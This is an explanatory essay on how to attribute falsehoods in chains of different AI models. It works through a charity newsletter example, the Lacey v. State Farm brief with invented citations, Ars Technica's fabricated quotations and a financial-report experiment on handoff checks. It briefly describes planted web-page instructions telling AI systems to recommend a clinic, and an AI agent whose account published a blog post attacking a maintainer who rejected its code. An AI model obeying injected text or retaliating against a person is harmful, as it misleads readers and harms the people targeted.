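# Which stage answers for a falsehood in a chain of different AI models

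## The chain, the faults and three meanings of accountability

Many AI systems write a text in several steps, with a separate call to a language model at each one. A chain is a sequence of models in which each works on the output of the one before. Each step is a stage, in which one model call or one person does a set task. A handoff is the point at which one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. A heterogeneous chain uses different models at different stages, often from different developers. A false claim can enter at any stage, and each later stage can catch it or pass it on. Someone who finds the claim in the finished text usually cannot tell from that text alone which stage introduced it.

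Such systems are in ordinary commercial use. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build AI agents, systems in which a model works through a task in steps and uses tools. Only 22 respondents with a deployed system said how many models it used, and 59% of them reported more than one. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had fixed the order of the tasks in advance instead of leaving it to a model.

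### Planner, drafter and stylizer

In a simple writing chain, a planner decides what to say, a drafter writes it out, and a stylizer rewrites the draft for tone or format. Existing systems divide the work in similar ways. In Anthropic's research tool, one Claude model plans the work, copies of a smaller Claude model search, and a separate agent handles the citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026) describes a chain that combines models from two companies to detect faults in industrial data, with two OpenAI models for analysis and planning and one Anthropic model to write the code. In a BBC trial reported in NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025), a BBC-trained model acts as a stylizer by putting reports from a partner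 news service into house style, and a senior journalist then checks the result.

In this invented example, a health charity uses a three-stage chain to write items for its newsletter, and an employee asks for a short piece on a new drug. The only source is a report of one trial of 212 adults, which concludes that the drug "may reduce relapse".

| Stage | Receives | Produces | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
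| Planner | The employee's request and the trial report | "Present the proof that the drug works. Trial of 212 adults; may reduce relapse." | The later versions of the text |
| Drafter | The plan | "There is now proof: a trial of 2,120 adults found that the drug may reduce relapse." | The request and the report |
| Stylizer | The draft and a style guide | "Proof at last: the drug reduces relapse, a trial of 2,120 adults found." | The request, the report and the plan |

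The planner's brief calls for proof that the source does not contain. The drafter multiplies the size of the trial by ten. The stylizer drops "may", which turns a possibility into a result. Each change is small, and the final sentence reads more smoothly than an accurate one would.

The last column of the table reflects choices by whoever built the chain, though some common tools make the same choices by default. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a subagent (a helper model that a main model calls on for part of a task) receives its own instructions, the task as the main model words it, its tools, and a project file if the developer loads one. It does not receive the main model's conversation or search results. Only the subagent's final message goes back to the main model, which may summarize even that. Agents from different organisations see even less of each other. The A2A protocol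 lets one company's agent delegate work to another's. Ghumare (2026) explains in the guide *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the client gets a description of the agent and the status of the task but cannot see the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

A builder can give later stages more context. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a chain of planner, executor and critic in which the critic received the original question and both earlier answers. The extra input costs money. Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, point out that a single call holds all the context at once, whereas a chain must supply it again at every stage, so the volume of input grows roughly with the number of stages. Leaving the trial report out of the stylizer's input is therefore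 cheaper.

### Why builders mix models

Price is the most obvious reason to use different models in one chain. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) lists three Anthropic models whose output costs $5, $15 and $25 per million tokens (word fragments). A builder who gives the routine stages to the cheapest model pays a fifth of the top price for their output.

A chain also generates more text than a single call, however, and Zettl and Gosmar work out when the discount makes up for it. Suppose the chain produces α times as many output tokens as one call to the expensive model would, the cheap model writes a fraction f of them, and the cheap model's price is a fraction r of the expensive one's. If output dominates the bill, the chain's cost relative to the single call is

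α[(1 − f) + f·r],

and the chain saves money only when this is below 1. At r = 0.2, the ratio between the cheapest and dearest models above, a chain that triples the output has to give the cheap model more than 83% of the writing.

The two researchers then ran the comparison on 135 programming tasks. A planner, coder and reviewer that all used the expensive model cost 3.22 times as much as one call to it and solved no more tasks. With the cheap model as planner and reviewer, the chain cost 0.39 times as much as before, still more than the single call, and the share of tasks solved fell by 6.7 percentage points. The cheap reviewer had final control over code that the expensive model had written, much as a cheap stylizer has final control over a draft, but the result may not apply to prose. *Dr. MAS* (2026) reports a better result on search tasks with models trained together by reinforcement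 learning. Using smaller models in two of three roles cut the cost by 41.8% and left performance nearly unchanged.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also had other reasons for mixing models. Some needed a speech model alongside a text model, or a chemistry model alongside a general one. Others ended up with a mix because their prompts and tests depended on how the old model behaved, so they kept it running when a newer model broke the workflow. Several teams said that the cost of running models was negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose time the models saved.

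Models also differ in what they do well. Barrak compared three on exam-style questions from the AGIEval benchmark, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 92.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone scored 43.7%. A chain with Gemini as planner, a Claude model as executor and GPT-4o as critic also scored 92.4% when the handoffs followed a fixed structure, but 87.1% with plain handoffs. GPT-4o, the weakest model, came last both times, but the chain scored below Gemini alone only with plain handoffs, so a poor result cannot be attributed simply to the weakest model.

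### Three faults and the evidence each one needs

A factual error, or falsehood, is a claim in the output that is untrue, or that the output states with more certainty than its source supports. The figure of 2,120 adults is untrue, and leaving out "may" makes the claim too certain. The figure is also a hallucination, a claim that a model produces without support from its sources. To detect both errors, a checker needs to compare the claim with the trial report. The finished sentence alone is not enough, since a trial of 2,120 adults is as plausible as one of 212. Comparing the sentence with the plan would expose the wrong number, because the planner copied the figure correctly, but not the word "proof", which the planner added.

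A value violation is output that breaks the conduct rules set by the developer or operator. The operator is the organisation that runs the chain, here the charity. Suppose the charity forbids its newsletter to urge readers towards a particular treatment, and the stylizer ends the item with "Ask your doctor for it today." That sentence makes no factual claim, so the checker cannot detect the violation by comparing it with the trial report. It needs the text of the rule. The checker may not have that text, because a developer who writes the rule into the main model's standing instructions does not automatically give it to the other models. According to Anthropic's guide, subagents do not receive those instructions.

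Injected content is text that an outsider has planted in material the chain reads, either as an instruction or as a false claim. A seller might hide a line in the web page that carries the trial report, telling AI systems to recommend a certain clinic, or might add a sentence saying that the drug has no side effects. If the drafter repeats that sentence, a checker that compares the draft with the source will find a perfect match. The checker also needs evidence about who wrote the passage and whether the chain had any reason to trust that person or take orders from them.

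In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record how agents reach their outputs, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers treat the same retrieved passage as evidence when they study citations and as a possible source of contamination when they study security. A passage can be both at once. The survey also distinguishes material that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it. A planted instruction can change what the chain writes without supporting any of it, so a list of sources attached to the finished text could omit the passage that did the harm.

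### Origin, duty to check and answerability

A stage can be "accountable" for a falsehood in several senses. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated senses of responsibility with the story of a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells it. The captain's post made him responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, his conduct was a cause of the wreck, and the courts held him liable for it. The captain was responsible in all three senses, but in a chain of models they can apply to different stages and different organisations.

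*Origin* is the stage that introduced the fault, which Barrak defines as the earliest stage whose mistake remains unrepaired in the final output. If the planner gets an answer wrong, the executor corrects it and the critic makes it wrong again, the origin is the critic. Barrak's tasks were multiple-choice questions with one answer each, but a sentence of prose can contain several claims, and the origin of each must be judged separately. In the charity's item, the planner introduced "proof", the drafter introduced the number and the stylizer dropped "may".

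A stage can be a cause of a falsehood without being its origin. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), building on Hart, counts anything as causally responsible if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the planner may be partly responsible for the loss of "may", because a draft that announces proof and then says "may" sounds inconsistent, which gives a stylizer working for smoothness a reason to remove the hedge.

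*Duty to check* belongs to whichever stage the operator has assigned to catch the fault. Suppose the charity tells the planner, the only stage with the trial report, to compare the draft with the report before the stylizer gets it. This is a handoff check, a test of one stage's output before the next stage receives it. If the planner passes the figure of 2,120, it has failed at a task it had the means to perform. Porter and colleagues propose that a task should be practically achievable, given the capabilities and support of whoever holds it. Assigning the check to the stylizer would not meet this condition, because the stylizer doesn't have the report.

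*Answerability* determines which person or organisation must correct the fault and pay for the harm. A model cannot be answerable. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, and that they cannot be liable. A person or organisation can be answerable without having done anything wrong. Johnson's entry gives the example of strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

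The drafter introduced the wrong number, the planner had the duty to check it, and the charity that published the item has to answer for it. The stylizer dropped the "may", and nobody had a duty to catch that error because the only check came before the stylizer's turn. The charity must still print the correction. It might try to recover its costs from a contractor that built the chain or from a model's developer, but finding the error's origin does not settle that claim, which depends on the charity's contracts and the law.

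Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, doubt that responsibility can be assigned so neatly. They argue that no single actor controls every link in such a system, so responsibility for a failure is spread across all of them and none clearly answers for it. To make blame less vague, they propose looking behind the phrase "the system decided" for the people who set the system's objectives, permissions and use. In the charity's case, that leads to whoever placed the only check before the last rewrite. The difficulty they describe is real when the stages belong to different companies and none can inspect the others, but it is much smaller when one operator arranged all the stages.

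### How small errors compound

Suppose each stage that receives a correct claim preserves it with probability p. The chance that the claim comes through n stages intact is then pⁿ. With p = 0.95, about 86% of claims survive three stages and about 60% survive ten. Dastidar (2026) works through the same ten-stage case in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*. For better models, with p = 0.99, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives 90.4% over ten stages. Ten is a realistic length, since 68% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, though not every such step hands a text to another model.

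The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a claim that has survived one stage is no more or less likely to survive the next. Real claims differ in how fragile they are. A hedge such as "may" is at risk in every rewrite, while the name of a drug is fairly safe. If all ten stages would damage the same 5% of claims, 95% survive, but if each would damage a different 5%, only half do. The 60% figure is near the bottom of that range. Mixing models could bring the survival rate closer to 50%, because models from different developers may well damage different claims.

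It also assumes that no stage repairs anything. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) offers some support for this assumption, since it reports that a language-model agent typically accepts a dubious result and builds on it, where a human colleague might question it. But later models do repair some errors, and a model that would not have made a given mistake may be well placed to notice it, if it has the evidence. Dastidar therefore adds terms to the formula for errors that a check catches and fixes, and for correct work that it spoils after a false alarm. When the spoiled work outweighs the fixes, adding a check makes the chain less reliable.

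## A court brief and a news article with invented sources

People also accept dubious work from an earlier stage and build on it. In April 2025, lawyers from two firms filed a brief in the California case *Lacey v. State Farm*. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. One lawyer had used AI tools for part of the research, and nobody had checked the results. The case is unusually well documented because the lawyers had to explain under oath what each of them had done.

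Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, over its handling of a claim. They disagreed about which internal documents State Farm could withhold as privileged, for instance because they contained legal advice. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outside official who handles part of a case. He asked both sides for short briefs on the privilege dispute.

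### How the citations reached the brief

A partner at Ellis George, one of Lacey's two law firms, was busy preparing for a trial and sent his colleagues an outline instead of a draft. According to his sworn declaration, he had used the legal research products CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, and Google's general-purpose Gemini. He did not mention these tools when he emailed the outline to the second firm, K&L Gates, and nobody there asked where the citations came from.

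An associate at K&L Gates wrote the brief. He found more cases on Westlaw, a legal database, and verified those, but he assumed the citations in the outline were already sound. The sworn declarations show that everyone made a similar assumption.

| Person | Work on the brief | Assumption about the outline's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis George partner | Wrote the outline with AI tools | The drafters would check them |
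| K&L Gates associate | Drafted the brief | The partner had already checked them |
| K&L Gates partner | Commented on the draft | The final preparation would include a check |
| Ellis George partner, at filing | Took charge of the final version | Someone had completed the check |

Any of these lawyers could have checked the citations, since a lawyer, unlike the charity's stylizer, can look up a source. The associate had just done so for his own citations, but no one was assigned to check the rest.

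The Ellis George partner also said that the drafters had added the vast majority of the cases themselves. The special master traced the bad research to the outline. If both are right, most of the errors were in the few citations that came from the outline, and the error rate among those was far higher than the one in three for the whole brief. A provenance record would have shown the associate which citations they were.

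The exact origin of the errors remains unknown. The partner could not tell whether one of the tools had returned false information or he had made mistakes copying out his research. The special master blamed the AI tools, but in his order he did not attribute any error to a particular one of the three. The firms had no record of which product had supplied which citation, so they could not have taken a specific complaint to a supplier.

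### What a check had to compare

Some of the bad citations took more work to expose than others. *Booth v. Allstate* and *Davis v. City of Santa Ana* appear not to exist, so a checker can catch them by searching for their names. *National Steel Products v. Superior Court* is a real decision from 1985, but the brief quoted a passage that is not in it. A checker has to open the decision and look for the passage to catch that error. Other citations gave the wrong page, which the special master considered among the milder errors.

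A spot check would probably have revealed the problem, provided that the checker read the decisions. Suppose a lawyer had picked five of the 27 citations at random. With nine faulty ones among them, the chance that all five are sound is

(18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) / (27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) ≈ 0.11,

so a careful reading of five would have turned up at least one error about 89% of the time. If the lawyer had only confirmed that each case existed, and exactly two did not, the figure falls to about 34%. Software that looks up case names is cheap to add to a chain, but it does the weaker of these two checks.

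The lawyers pointed out in their defence that the brief had not misstated the law. Several of the invented quotations expressed principles that real courts have accepted. The special master called this a weak excuse, but it helps to explain why several lawyers read the drafts without noticing anything odd. He noticed only because he found the authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked them up to learn more. By his own account, he came close to putting the false material into a judicial order, where other lawyers could have cited it.

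### The warning and the second filing

The brief reached the special master at about noon on 14 April. Shortly after four that afternoon, he emailed the lawyers that he could not find *Booth* or the passage from *National Steel*. At roughly the same time, an assistant at Ellis George sent in an amended version with what she described as a cosmetic change to some screenshots. The amended version still contained both false citations, and the invented quotation now had a string of stray letters in the middle.

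A third version followed at about six. It replaced *Booth* with an Arizona decision and the invented quotation with a real sentence from *National Steel*, cited to the wrong page. The K&L Gates associate wrote that the two references had been "inadvertently included" and that the lawyers had now dealt with them. About half a dozen other AI errors remained in the text.

The K&L Gates partner's declaration shows why the repair was so narrow. By then he could see that something had gone wrong with the citation check, but he was confident that the problem was limited to the two passages and thought formatting and submission difficulties had most likely caused it. He was wrong about the cause, because formatting trouble can scramble a citation, as it apparently did in the second version, but it does not produce a fictitious case with a name, a volume number and a quotation. If the research was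 at fault, every citation from the outline was suspect.

The next day the special master ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, disclose any use of AI and review every citation in the first version. They had finished by 18 April, so fully checking a ten-page brief took no more than three days, even with sworn statements to prepare. The lawyers did this check after three filings. It still left a discrepancy, because the special master had found the genuine *National Steel* sentence on page 483, while the declarations gave page 477 for the same point.

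### How the order divides fault

In his order of May 2025, the special master named three failures. The first was the undisclosed use of AI for the outline, which he said had put the other lawyers "in harm's way". Second, neither firm checked the citations before filing. Third, and "perhaps most egregiously", the lawyers refiled after a warning without adequately disclosing the use of AI. He concluded that the lawyers had together acted recklessly, in a manner "tantamount to bad faith".

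The undisclosed use of AI concerns the origin of the fault, and the missing citation check concerns the duty to check. Refiling concerns what a stage does once it has evidence of an error. Before the email, the lawyers at K&L Gates could say that they had trusted an experienced colleague. Afterwards, they knew that the research contained a case nobody could find. The order treats their conduct after the email as worse, even though the refiled brief contained fewer errors than the first.

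Each firm had argued that the other was better placed to prevent the mistake. K&L Gates wrote that its lawyers had not used AI, that it blocks AI tools for anyone without specific training, and that it had neither signed nor filed the brief. Ellis George replied that its partner had used tools designed for lawyers (his declaration also lists Gemini), that he had not meant the outline as a guide, and that he expected the people drafting the brief to check its cases. Both accounts are plausible, and together they describe a chain in which no one was responsible for checking. K&L Gates's defence is weaker for the third filing than for the first, because its own associate had vouched for the corrections in writing.

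The special master called the affair a "collective debacle" and did not try to apportion the blame between the two firms. He ordered them to pay $31,100, made up of $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs, and made them jointly and severally liable. This means that the party owed the money can collect the whole sum from either firm, and the firms then settle between themselves how much each one pays. The insurer did not have to show which firm had caused which part of the harm. As the ABA Journal noted, the special master sanctioned none of the individual lawyers. He accepted their apologies as sincere.

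He also struck out the briefs and refused Lacey access to the documents she had been seeking. She had done nothing wrong and owed none of the money, but she lost the motion. The special master acknowledged this and reasoned that lawyers will avoid such shortcuts if a client can lose a case over them. The suppliers of the three AI products had no part in the proceedings.

### A refusal and a second model

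Ten months later, a shorter chain produced a similar fault at the news site Ars Technica. On 13 February 2026 it published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library. Shambaugh had turned down a code contribution from what he took to be an AI agent, and a blog post attacking him by name then appeared under the agent's account. Several quotations that the article attributed to Shambaugh's blog were not in it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives one example, about how hard it will become to separate human intent from machine output. Shambaugh wrote that he had never spoken to Ars Technica and had not said or written the words.

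Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, described what happened in a statement that appears in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He wanted to add material from a new post on the blog to a draft from the day before. He asked an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract passages from the post word for word for his notes. The tool refused on content policy grounds because the post described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words. He was working from bed with a fever and did not check the quotations against the blog before he put them in the draft.

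Some later accounts leave out the refusal. Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, writes only that the first tool failed to work. The refusal matters to anyone who builds a chain because it changed the task as well as the model. The first tool had instructions to copy passages exactly. By Edwards's account, ChatGPT received the same text with a question about why the first tool had rejected it, which did not call for exact wording. A chain that automatically sends refused text to a second model can go wrong in the same way, unless the second model also receives the original instructions and its output goes through the same check.

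The accounts also differ slightly on where the falsehood began. In *Editor's Note* (2026), Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, wrote of "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". Edwards described a paraphrase that he had failed to verify. If ChatGPT presented its own sentences as quotations, the falsehood began there. If it gave a summary and Edwards mistook that for the original wording, the falsehood began when he copied the summary into his notes as a quotation, because a fair paraphrase is false only when presented as someone's exact words. The ChatGPT conversation would show which happened, but neither the note nor Edwards's statement reproduces it.

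Checking would have been easier than in *Lacey*. The blog post was only a couple of pages long, according to Aftermath, and Edwards already had the text. He could have searched it for each quotation, and a few lines of code could do the same at every handoff. Such a search would have caught sentences that were not in the source at all, though it would not catch genuine quotations that are misleading out of context. Edwards said that his co-author had trusted him to supply accurate quotations and had no part in the error. The K&L Gates associate had relied on the outline in much the same way.

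Both organisations already had rules about AI. K&L Gates restricted its own lawyers' access to the tools, but this did not stop AI research from arriving by email from another firm. Ars Technica prohibited AI-generated material unless the site labelled it and used it for demonstration. Edwards said that he and his colleague had written the article themselves and that he had used AI only to collect source material for an outline. Rules about who may use a tool or who writes the final text do not replace checking each quotation and citation at the handoff.

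The consequences differed from those in *Lacey*, where the special master spared the individual lawyers and made their firms pay. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and Fisher apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. He said that a review of recent work had found no further problems and that the incident appeared to be isolated. Edwards publicly took full responsibility, and the site later dismissed him, as Dupré reported. The two outcomes still overlap, because the publisher also answered for the error, to its readers and to the man it had misquoted. Edwards answered to his employer, and the court order did not deal with what the law firms owed their own staff or did to them.

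### Liability when the suppliers differ

No AI supplier had to answer for the errors in either case. European product law can make suppliers liable too, if the error causes certain kinds of harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Following a correction in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that day, but Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Suppose a company sells a health app that combines one developer's planner with another's drafter, and a defect in the drafter leads the app to give a patient ten times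 the correct dose. The patient can claim from the drafter's developer and from the company, which is liable for defective components that it built into the app. The two are jointly and severally liable, and whichever pays can try to recover money from the other under national law. The patient does not have to show which model introduced the error to claim from the company, but this matters when the suppliers divide the cost. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from the company's instructions.

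The patient still has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the patient makes a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts this. The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so it does not itself require anyone to keep logs of each stage. But the recitals (explanatory notes) to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the Council's text of the law, extend the presumption to products that lack logging required by other rules. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. The directive would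 therefore not cover the law firms' $31,100, a purely economic loss, or the false quotations in the Ars Technica article, unless the quotations had caused a recognised injury. Under the recitals, information is not a product, although AI systems are, and courts will have to decide how that distinction applies to a false AI-generated sentence. Other claims depend on contracts and other liability rules. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring it back.

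## A four-stage financial report: how wrong figures become hard to detect

Nobody can rerun the chains in *Lacey* or at Ars Technica with a check in a different place, but an experiment allows that comparison. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in a four-stage chain that writes financial reports and counted how many reached the finished text, with and without checks. They advise builders to check the first handoff before any other, because each rewriting makes a wrong figure harder to recognise. Their data give this advice some support, but none of their runs tests it directly, and their formula for how errors escape does not fit their results.

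### The chain and the planted errors

A researcher stage extracts figures from a company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An analyst stage computes ratios and yearly changes from those figures, a writer stage turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer stage checks the prose for internal consistency. Each later stage receives only the text of the stage before it, so only the researcher stage has access to the filings.

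The assignments came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings with answers written by experts. *AgenticRAG* (2026) counts 84 documents behind these questions, averaging 143 pages or about 117,000 tokens, so sending the source document to all four stages would be expensive. Singh and Pawar left out ten questions that had no figures to alter and used a model to turn the other 140 into longer assignments with several parts.

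After the researcher stage finished, a script changed two or three of its figures for each question. It raised or lowered sums of money and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. Of the 346 errors, 270 were dollar amounts. The origin of every error is therefore known, and the experiment measures only what happens to it afterwards.

### From a wrong cost to an approved paragraph

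The paper illustrates the process with Boeing's costs, which the altered text gives as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion.

| Stage | Form of the error | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion | The matching line of the filing |
| Analyst | Costs rose by 8.3% | Both years' costs and a calculation |
| Writer | Costs rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions | The same, and evidence about the cause |
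| Reviewer | Approval of a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning" | The filing, which this stage does not have |

The reviewer stage is supposed to check the figure but lacks the means to do so. Its approval adds no evidence that the figure is correct, though a reader who sees that the report passed review might assume it does.

Boeing (2023) reported costs of $63.1 billion for 2022 and $59.3 billion for 2021, a rise of 6.5%. A 2022 figure of $71.2 billion would mean a rise of 20.1%, so the 8.3% in the example does not follow from the planted error. A reviewer with the 2021 costs could have found the mismatch by calculating the rise. The false figure is also higher than Boeing's revenue of $66.6 billion, which might have prompted a question, though Boeing did lose money that year. A consistency check can therefore expose some wrong figures without the filing, as long as the earlier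 stages keep the related figures in the text. The reviewer loses its best evidence when the writer stage cuts the 2021 costs to save space.

### Detection at each stage

In the first experiment, all four stages ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Singh and Pawar applied two detectors to the output of every stage. One was a judge, the larger model GPT-4o, which they instructed to act as a forensic auditor and flag suspicious claims, without access to the correct figures. The other was a numeric matcher, ordinary code that checked whether the figures in the text were within 1% of reference values.

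| Output examined | GPT-4o judge | Numeric matcher | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors' detection rates fell most at the analyst stage, where raw figures turn into ratios that a checker has to recalculate. They each fell another seven or eight points at the writer stage. The reviewer stage made little difference, and the matcher found slightly more errors after it than before. Neither detector found 82 of the errors (23.7%) in the final output.

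The matcher still found 67.1% of the errors at the last stage, so Singh and Pawar's explanation for the decline cannot be right for most of them. They say that rewriting nearly irreversibly destroys the information needed to verify the original claim. The paper's appendix traces individual errors from stage to stage. In 30 cases, both detectors missed an error at one stage and at least one found it later. Seven of those misses were at the first stage, where the paper elsewhere describes every error as detectable.

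Some of the decline probably happens simply because the writer stage, limited to 500 words, has to leave figures out. In the third experiment, which used a different model, about two fifths of the altered figures were missing from the finished report even when nothing checked them. A detector cannot find a figure that the writer stage has dropped, but the percentages still count it as a miss because they are shares of all 346 errors. Such a miss does no harm unless a ratio or conclusion based on the figure remains in the report.

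The judge's results are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no false-alarm rate for it. A model told to look for suspicious claims may also flag sound ones. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) altered figures in the accounts of 43 large US companies and asked models whether each set of accounts was consistent. Nine of 14 complete model runs flagged 95–100% of the error-free accounts. One run found 79.0% of the errors in rounded accounts with no false alarms. A catch rate alone does not distinguish a judge like that, which would be useful at a handoff, from one that would stop nearly every report.

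To test whether better judges would solve the problem, Singh and Pawar ran a second experiment in which four more models checked the researcher stage's output, again without the correct figures. Meta's Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 found 87.0%, with models from Google and DeepSeek in between. All four caught wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, since a profit margin that is off by ten points often looks absurd and a cost that is off by 15% usually does not. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling, which is a fair description for a plausible figure with nothing nearby to contradict it, such as the 2,120 adults in the charity's newsletter. But the gap of almost 36 points between the worst and best judges shows that the choice of model still matters a great deal.

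### Handoff checks against a final check

The third experiment ran the chain in three versions, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role. One version had no checks, one had a final check applied only to the finished text, and one had handoff checks after each of the first three stages. Both kinds of check used a numeric matcher, now with a tolerance of 2%. When a handoff check found a wrong figure, it added an instruction for the next stage to use the corrected one. The main measure was the survival rate, the share of known errors still present in the final output.

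| Result | No check | Final check | Handoff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors counted as corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Handoff checks removed errors and added about 0.9 seconds per report. Only one of the 266 errors they flagged was a false alarm.

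They also seem to have lowered the quality of the reports by 0.51 points compared with the final check. Singh and Pawar attribute this mostly to missing numbers. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next stage dropped the wrong figure without replacing it with the right one, which left a gap in the argument. They propose giving the next stage the correct value directly. They point out that the score measured internal consistency without reference to the filings, so a smooth report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

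The loss of quality from handoff checks may be smaller than it looks. The final check changed no text, yet the reports in that version scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check. That gap can only come from chance differences between the runs or in the scoring, and it is more than half the size of the apparent loss. The same reasoning applies to the 2.3-point improvement in survival that the paper credits to the final check, because the check could not remove errors without changing the report.

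### Placement or the power to repair

In Singh and Pawar's design, errors could be corrected when a handoff check found them, but only reported when the final check did. Placement was therefore not the only variable, contrary to what they write. A fair comparison would send the finished report back for repair whenever the final check found a wrong figure.

In the first experiment, the matcher found 67.1% of all the planted errors in the reviewer stage's output. If a final check found the same share of the surviving errors in the third experiment, and a repair step fixed every one, the survival rate would fall from 58.4% to about 19%. This estimate is rough because real repairs would sometimes fail and the two experiments used different models. Still, 19% is close enough to the 16.2% for handoff checks that the ability to repair could explain most of the difference between the two versions.

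Late repair is harder, though, which is the best argument for checking early. Suppose the final check replaces $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion in the report on Boeing. If the analyst stage had calculated correctly from the false figure, the report would still say that costs rose by 20.1%, and might still attribute this mostly fictitious increase to supply chain disruptions. Someone would have to find and redo everything that depended on the wrong number. Correcting the figure at the first handoff avoids this work because the analyst stage has not yet calculated anything. The survival rate appears to cover only the altered figures, so it would not measure this benefit.

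The matcher also had reference values that few working systems could provide: the benchmark's correct answers, the passages that supported them, and the researcher stage's output from before the script altered it. That output contained the figure that the script replaced. A real chain has only the filing, which is full of other numbers. If the researcher stage gave Boeing's costs as $78 billion, an error of about the size used in the experiment, a simple matcher would accept it because the company held inventories of $78.2 billion. To catch the mistake, the matcher would have to compare the figure with the correct line of the accounts.

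Some early checks need no reference values. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, tested a program that evaluates both sides of each equation as a model writes out its mathematical working. If the two sides differ, the program discards whatever the model wrote after the faulty line, adds a note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue from there. Across three models, this raised accuracy by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points and used 6–7% more tokens. It worked best on problems that a model could solve on only some attempts.

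A similar program could flag the 8.3% in the Boeing example if the text included both years' costs. It would not flag a correct calculation based on a false starting figure. Elimelech and colleagues compared their method with no checking, within single models, so their result supports correcting errors promptly but does not show that correcting them later would work less well.

### Three checks that miss the same errors

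To generalise their results, Singh and Pawar model the chain as a Markov process, in which the chance of what happens next depends only on the current state. An error starts as a raw fact, then becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally invisible. At each handoff it has some probability of escaping the check. The authors take these probabilities from the share of errors that each check failed to flag, which was 24.6% at the first, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. They then multiply:

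0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

The model therefore predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, but 16.2% survived in the experiment. The paper attributes the gap to rounding, unit conversion and format changes that interfered with the matcher.

Multiplying the three checks' miss rates gives the probability that an error escapes all three, if the checks miss errors independently. In the experiment, 23.1% of errors escaped all three, more than twice the predicted share. The first check missed 85 errors. If the second had flagged those at its overall rate of 51.7%, it would have caught 44 of them, but the second and third checks together caught five.

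All three checks were prone to missing the same errors because they relied on the same kind of matching. If the matcher has no reference value for a figure, or cannot read its format, it will probably fail again at the next handoff. Running it three times therefore gives the builder little more information than running it once.

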